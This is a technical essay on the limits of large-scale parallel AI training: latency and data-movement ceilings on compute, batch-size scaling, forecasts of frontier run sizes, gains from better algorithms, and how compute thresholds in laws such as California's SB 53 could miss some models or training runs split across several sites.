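Fixed delays can still waste time in much smaller clusters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers trained the Apertus language models on up to 4,096 GPUs. Many small data exchanges slowed the training even though the network had spare capacity. After the engineers bundled the exchanges and made other fixes, the 70-billion-parameter model kept about 80 percent of its efficiency at the largest scale, with the total work held constant.

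### How far the delay limit can move

The limit on compute grows with the square of the batch size and of the training time, and shrinks with the square of the number of layers and of the delay. The table changes one number at a time:

| Change | Largest model, in parameters | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 trillion | 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 5,750 trillion | 4 × 10³³ |
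| 60 layers | 730 trillion | 6 × 10³¹ |
| Delay of 0.9 microseconds | 3,650 trillion | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| Delay of 50 microseconds | 66 trillion | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| 214 tokens per parameter | 34 trillion | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Nine months | 1,100 trillion | 1.4 × 10³² |

Using a batch of 63 million tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 did, raises the limit about 250-fold, more than any other change in the table, and requires no new hardware.

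The limit could be higher or lower, depending on delays. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in delay, to 0.9 microseconds, is about the most that anything like present technology allows, because that is only several times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory. Epoch AI adds that delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware. Epoch AI separately calculated the 50 microseconds in the table for an all-reduce across 16 servers, where messages pass up and down a tree of switches. At that delay, the hard limit would be only about 25 times the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which H100s start to lose efficiency.

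Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter (214 for Llama 3 70B), which makes the finished model cheaper to run. For a given amount of compute, such a model is smaller but needs more steps, so the limit on compute is inversely proportional to tokens per parameter. Training on fewer than 20 would raise the limit, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because the model would learn less from the same compute.

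For mixtures of experts, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 training tokens for every parameter the model stores, whether or not a given token uses it. DeepSeek-V3, which came out soon afterwards, is close to this, with 22 tokens per stored parameter. It stores 18 times as many parameters as each token uses, so at the same batch size its limit on compute would be 18 times lower than an ordinary model's. A batch √18, or 4.2, times as large would make up for that. DeepSeek's batch is about 16 times the 4 million tokens in the base case, so its limit is about 14 times higher than in the first row.

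### Batch size and depth in larger models

A model with hundreds of trillions of parameters would very likely be deeper and train with larger batches than a model from 2020. In the simulator, batch size grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters, or the sixth root of compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph base this on a conjecture that the noise scale is inversely proportional to the part of the loss that training could still remove. The closer a model's predictions come to real text, the more examples it takes to detect the remaining difference.

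Adding layers cancels most of the gain. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the number of layers grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.27, almost as fast as the batch in the simulator. With both rules, Epoch AI puts the delay limit at about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP. If the model could stay at 100 layers while the batch grew, the formula would give about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. But DeepMind had not tested whether its choice of depth was the best, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how much worse shallower models perform.

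The data-movement limit depends just as strongly on how fast the batch can grow:

| Source of the batch-size rule | Batch grows with compute C as | Data-movement limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's conjecture | C^0.17 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | C^0.235, at 20 tokens per parameter | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| DeepSeek (2024) | C^0.33 | 3 × 10³³ |

Zhang's fit appeared only days before the paper, and Epoch AI reports that using the fit gives a 150-fold increase. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call DeepSeek's rule "rather optimistic", partly because many of the models it was based on had trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

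Later evidence mostly favours faster growth in the critical batch size than the simulator assumes. Bergsma's team found nearly the same exponent as Zhang's. Developers have also used larger batches than the simulator's rule allows. Llama 3 405B was trained with batches of 16 million tokens, compared with about 9.5 million under the rule, and DeepSeek-V3 with 63 million, compared with about 27 million. If the models learned efficiently from these batches, the limit is several times higher than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP even without faster growth. Merrill's measurements are the main evidence against faster growth. If the critical batch size levels off at 17 million tokens, the limit would be roughly half as high.

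The exact figure is therefore very uncertain. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would use about 3,000 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as the longest runs used in Zhang's fit did.

### Power, chips and data

In 2024 Epoch AI also studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. For each of four constraints, it estimated the largest run that would be possible by then, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months. The ranges are meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the true value:

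| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Taking the four constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips, and considered delays a distant constraint. Data was the most uncertain constraint, because nobody knows how much a language model can learn from images and video.

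The calculation for delays is more detailed than the one above, counting four multiplications per layer instead of two and letting the number of layers grow with the model. With a batch of 60 million tokens and nine months of training, the limit is 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if every exchange stays within a server and 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP if exchanges have to cross between servers.

The ranking leaves out the data-movement limit, although according to a note in the same analysis, memory speed is likely to cause trouble before delays do. The omission is serious because that limit, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is only a tenth of the run that Epoch AI calls feasible. The difference in training time explains much of the conflict, since by the formula for efficient runs, training for nine months instead of three raises the limit ninefold, to about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three months would need faster links,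 larger batches or much wasted computing time.

Money could also run out first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

Later forecasts have mainly updated the figures for power and total compute. Epoch AI has since estimated that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, a narrower range than before. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of the report. Taking xAI's Grok 4 as the baseline, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 25 times the data-movement limit. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (March 2026) still cites both of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits unchanged.

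Estimates of the largest possible run depend heavily on batch size. Epoch AI's plan for a run across 23 sites calls for 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than twice the data-movement limit. The plan uses a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, whereas the simulator's rule would allow about 130 million for that type of mixture-of-experts model.

### The forecast of three years

When the limits appeared in late 2024, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected runs to reach the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years, but its own figures imply closer to four. The limit was 400 times the largest run, and a 400-fold increase takes 3.7 years at fivefold growth and 4.3 years at fourfold. At those rates, runs would reach the limit in the second half of 2028 or early 2029, not in late 2027.

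As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That run used a fortieth of the compute at which the simulated H100s begin to lose efficiency. Developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so someone may have done a larger run.

The size of data centres gives an upper bound for runs at a single site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 training runs a month, each with as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, that is 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, or about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Even then, a single run that used one of the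 world's largest data centres full-time would stay below the limit.

Developers spend only part of their computing power on their largest training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44 percent of its compute to run models for users, and experiments take up part of the rest. Josh You of Epoch AI calls it unrealistic to release a model 100 times larger every two years, because that would take a tenfold increase in computing capacity each year.

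Some leading models also need much less compute than the largest known run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a two-hundredth of the data-movement limit. Vladimir Nesov noted in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the statement covers only most of the models, so the most powerful ones may have used more. No known run has been large enough to test either limit.

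## 2018 to 2026: what parallel training has done to the pace of AI progress

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew much faster than chips improved. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute behind well-known AI results and found that the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

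OpenAI attributed part of the growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, and data parallelism had diminishing returns, so there was little reason to use more. Larger batches then helped raise that limit, as did methods that don't need them. In one project on OpenAI's list, 800 GPUs spent 28 days training 12,800 small networks to find the best design. The networks were independent, so each could use an ordinary batch.

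### What OpenAI predicted

In December 2018, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei announced the noise-scale results in a post for OpenAI. They expected useful batch sizes to keep growing, because stronger models reach a lower loss and harder tasks have noisier gradients. Developers could then train each model on more chips, which would sustain the fast growth of training compute. Capabilities might therefore rise rapidly within a few years, which made AI safety research urgent.

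Batches did grow, from 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 94 million for DeepSeek-V4 Pro in 2026. OpenAI's reasons for expecting this have held up less well. Later measurements link the critical batch size mainly to the amount of training data. Language models were also pretrained on the same task throughout, predicting the next token, so their growing batches are weak evidence about harder tasks.

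Training compute kept growing exponentially, but far more slowly than before. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, reported that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the earlier trend would have produced about ten doublings. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, only twice as many as AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that was the end point of OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest known run grew about 3,300-fold, or nearly threefold a year.

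Cost is a likely reason for the slowdown. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and expected cost to eventually limit growth. If that hardware cost $5 million, tenfold annual growth in compute would have required almost $600 billion of hardware for a single run by 2025, even if each year chips gave 1.35 times as much arithmetic per dollar and runs became 1.4 times as long.

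Capabilities did rise. Epoch AI contrasts the rudimentary text of GPT-2 in 2019 with the sophisticated problem-solving of GPT-4 in 2023. The three researchers who wrote the 2018 post now hold senior positions at Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

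### Longer runs, more chips and faster chips

A developer can increase a training run's compute by training for longer, using more chips or using faster ones. Epoch AI studied 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

Epoch AI also estimates that chips deliver 1.35 times as much arithmetic per dollar each year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, spending on chips has to supply the rest:

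4 ≈ 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.35 (better value) × 2.1 (more spending)

Better value can come from faster chips or cheaper ones, so this doesn't separate the number of chips from their speed. Published details of individual runs do. The table uses OpenAI's figures for two image classifiers, AlexNet and Xception, and Epoch AI's and Meta's for Llama 3 405B:

| Run | Chips | Peak speed per chip | Days | Utilisation | Compute |
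|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 | 1.6 teraFLOP/s | 5.5 | 33% (assumed) | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Xception (2016) | 60 | 8.5 teraFLOP/s | 30 | 33% (assumed) | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 | 1,000 teraFLOP/s | 72 | 41% | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

From Xception to Llama 3 405B, the number of chips grew 270-fold, the speed of each chip 120-fold and the length of the training run 2.4-fold. Part of the gain in chip speed came from replacing 32-bit arithmetic with 16-bit. Faster chips contributed almost as much as additional ones in this comparison, though three runs are too few to establish a trend.

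Of the changes that increased training compute, only adding chips called for larger batches, because more chips need either a larger batch or a more finely divided model. A longer run has more steps, and a faster chip finishes the same batch sooner as long as its memory and links to other chips keep up.

Developers have differed widely in how much they relied on larger batches to increase training compute. Training compute is 6 × parameters × batch size × steps, so it can grow only through more parameters, larger batches or more steps. Llama 3 405B used 120 times the compute of GPT-3, with 2.3 times as many parameters, batches about 4 times as large on average and about 13 times as many steps. DeepSeek-V3 used about 10 times the compute of GPT-3, with batches 20 times as large and 2.5 times as many steps, but only a fifth as many parameters per token.

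Meta could hardly have used its GPUs efficiently without the larger batch. With GPT-3's batch size, each of the 128 copies of Llama 3 405B would have had about three sequences per step to pass through its 16 pipeline stages. By the simple pipeline formula, the stages would have been idle 83 percent of the time.

Longer runs can't supply growth for much longer. A run that has to finish by a certain date can start early, with older chips and algorithms, or start late with better ones. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year, a run of T years achieves an amount of training proportional to

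T / g^T

The best length for a training run is 1/ln g years, where g is the factor by which algorithms and chips together improve each year. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year. With chips improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster.

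The formula also shows that parallel training becomes more valuable when algorithms improve faster. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length for a training run would be only 5.7 months, so developers would need more chips to do the same amount of training in that time.

### Saving time, not arithmetic

Parallel training shortens a run without reducing the arithmetic, and near the critical batch size it adds some. But shorter runs speed up research, as OpenAI pointed out in 2018, because researchers can learn from each result sooner. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and ten ideas to test. Each test takes 110 days on 1,000 chips, or 20 days on all 10,000 with a batch ten times as large, as in the example of the 2018 trade-off formula. The laboratory could run all ten tests at once and have every result after 110 days. Running them one after another would take 200 days, but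 the first result would come after 20, and the laboratory could use each result to choose the next test. Running them at once is better if the ideas are independent, but running them in turn can be better if each idea builds on the last.

### Algorithms and compute

A better algorithm reaches the same result with less compute. Researchers call this an efficiency gain, so a method that needs a third of the operations counts as a threefold gain. Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely.

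In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models using up to 10¹⁹ operations and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

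The table shows how much of the combined growth comes from compute if training compute grows fourfold a year. The shares are in logarithms, so that two equal factors count equally:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 69% |
| Epoch AI | 3-fold | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 44% |

These shares understate how much compute and algorithms depend on each other. Patel and Han argue that model research's main achievement was making more compute usable, by keeping large runs stable and fitting them into memory. Warm-up and ZeRO are examples. They barely help a small model on one chip, so a test at 10¹⁹ operations shows almost no benefit from them, but the largest runs would have failed without such methods.

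In December 2026 Kaplan argued that algorithms have improved so fast in recent years that they have dominated the growth in capabilities, challenging the older view that training compute drives progress. Kaplan also argued that the compute of a training run is now a much less informative measure of a model than its pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

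Some of the published numbers support Kaplan. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gain came after pretraining, largely from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 has the lower loss.

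Pretraining has improved too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, that the loss fell about seven times as fast from early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. The largest known run did not grow in that time. But OpenAI has not published how much compute each model took, so we can't tell whether algorithms, data or larger undisclosed runs caused the drop.

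Anthropic's figure of under 10²⁶ operations has a similar weakness, since it may not cover the company's strongest models. Even if it does, compute still matters for AI research. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for that work, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Large-scale parallel training also remains necessary. At the speed Fan and colleagues measured on NVIDIA's GB300, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 12,000 GPUs for three months.

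### Would AI-driven research have to wait?

AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies. If they did all of it, each improvement in software would produce better researchers, which could improve the software faster still. Supporters of this idea call the result a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual test for it:

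r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips if r is above 1, but diminishing returns slow it down if r is below 1.

One objection is that training takes time. A million AIs doing research could discover a better algorithm overnight, but they would have to train a new model before they became smarter. If each run takes three months, there can be only four generations a year, however many ideas they have. More chips would not shorten the runs much, because raising the batch size beyond the critical batch size saves few training steps.

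The research group Forethought took up this retraining problem in 2025. The main reply is that a developer can use better algorithms to shorten its runs. Suppose each generation makes training four times as efficient, and the developer uses a factor of two to train a stronger model and the other factor of two to halve the length of the run. The runs then take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, and they add up to less than 6 months however many there are. This doesn't require larger batches, since each run has fewer steps.

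Developers may not have to train each model from scratch either. In the discussion that backslashN started on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov infers from the published losses that OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue training existing models. Anthropic's chart includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, each with a lower loss and a higher capability score than the one before. New generations therefore already arrive less than three months apart.

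Better algorithms don't shorten every delay. In reinforcement learning, long answers limit how often developers can update a model. At one update every 75 seconds, 10,000 updates take almost nine days, no matter how many chips are used. Retraining is therefore more likely to limit the speed of an intelligence explosion than to prevent one.

Another objection is that experiments run at the same time cannot build on one another's results, so researchers learn less from a thousand experiments run at once than from a thousand run in succession. If the researchers are copies of the same model, many of them may also have the same ideas. Each additional AI researcher would then add less progress than the one before, especially if they had to share a fixed supply of chips.

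This is less of a problem where experiments are small and independent. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that much past progress in data was the kind automated researchers could find by training on different selections of text and comparing the results. A run of 10¹⁹ operations, the largest in their study, takes about seven hours on one H100, and thousands of such tests could run in parallel.

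Small tests are useful only if their results carry over to large runs, and the benefit of many improvements depends on scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixtures of experts make training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Past gains in efficiency may therefore have depended heavily on the growth of training compute, which would largely stop if the number of chips were fixed.

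Davidson accepts the point but expects the correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the second model. The algorithms appear to have improved 3.3-fold. For a fair test, the company should train the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. These numbers are also invented, but in this example the correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, enough to turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

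The companies keep most of their internal evidence secret. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

The recent speed-up in public test scores has more than one possible explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, roughly when reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning arrived. The blogger nostalgebraist, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, with one such speed-up each. Many people credit AI coding agents with the later speed-up, but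 nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the later speed-up is not evidence that AI-driven research has begun to accelerate itself.

### Compute thresholds in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, a law that applies the threshold to each model separately misses some of the most capable ones. A law that covers a whole developer once any of its models exceeds the threshold would miss fewer.

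Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers and favour well-funded ones, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. The worry is reasonable, since about 1,200 GB300 GPUs could complete a training run of that size in three months. But Sacks also says the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, while Anthropic's figures suggest that most of its 2026 models would be less than ten times above it.

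Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem for long. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If they improve sixfold a year, that will happen in about 15 months.

The count also depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish training. By the 2018 trade-off formula, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train at the critical batch size would take only 0.66 × 10²⁶ at a tenth of that size, but would need 5.5 times as many steps. A developer willing to wait could therefore train the same model and stay below the threshold.

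Pachocki instead proposes limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, and that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In its example, the share falls from 66 to 20 percent. The limit would cover experiments as well as the final training run, which matters if most progress now comes from algorithms, but auditors would have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from other research.

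International agreements face a similar difficulty. A proposal called Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters may be enough to train them. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require, and estimates that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods.

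### Rules that assume a single site

A regulator who watches only the largest data centres could miss some smaller training runs. A three-month run of 10²⁶ operations would use 12,000 GPUs and draw about 32 megawatts, assuming about 2.7 kilowatts per GPU as in Epoch AI's 23-site plan. Large data centres can draw hundreds of megawatts.

If a regulator counted each site separately, the largest training runs could escape limits on their size by spreading across several sites. Epoch AI's planned run of 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations, for example, would count as 23 runs of about 2 × 10²⁷. Google and Meta have already trained single models in several buildings, and Google has data centres in 15 American states.

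Splitting a training run across sites doesn't change how many chips it uses or how much arithmetic they do, so a rule could count all the chips a developer uses, wherever they are. Regulators could also look for the very high-capacity data links that synchronous training needs between distant sites, but low-communication training needs far less capacity. Counting chips by owner becomes harder when many owners contribute to one model, as they did for Covenant-72B.
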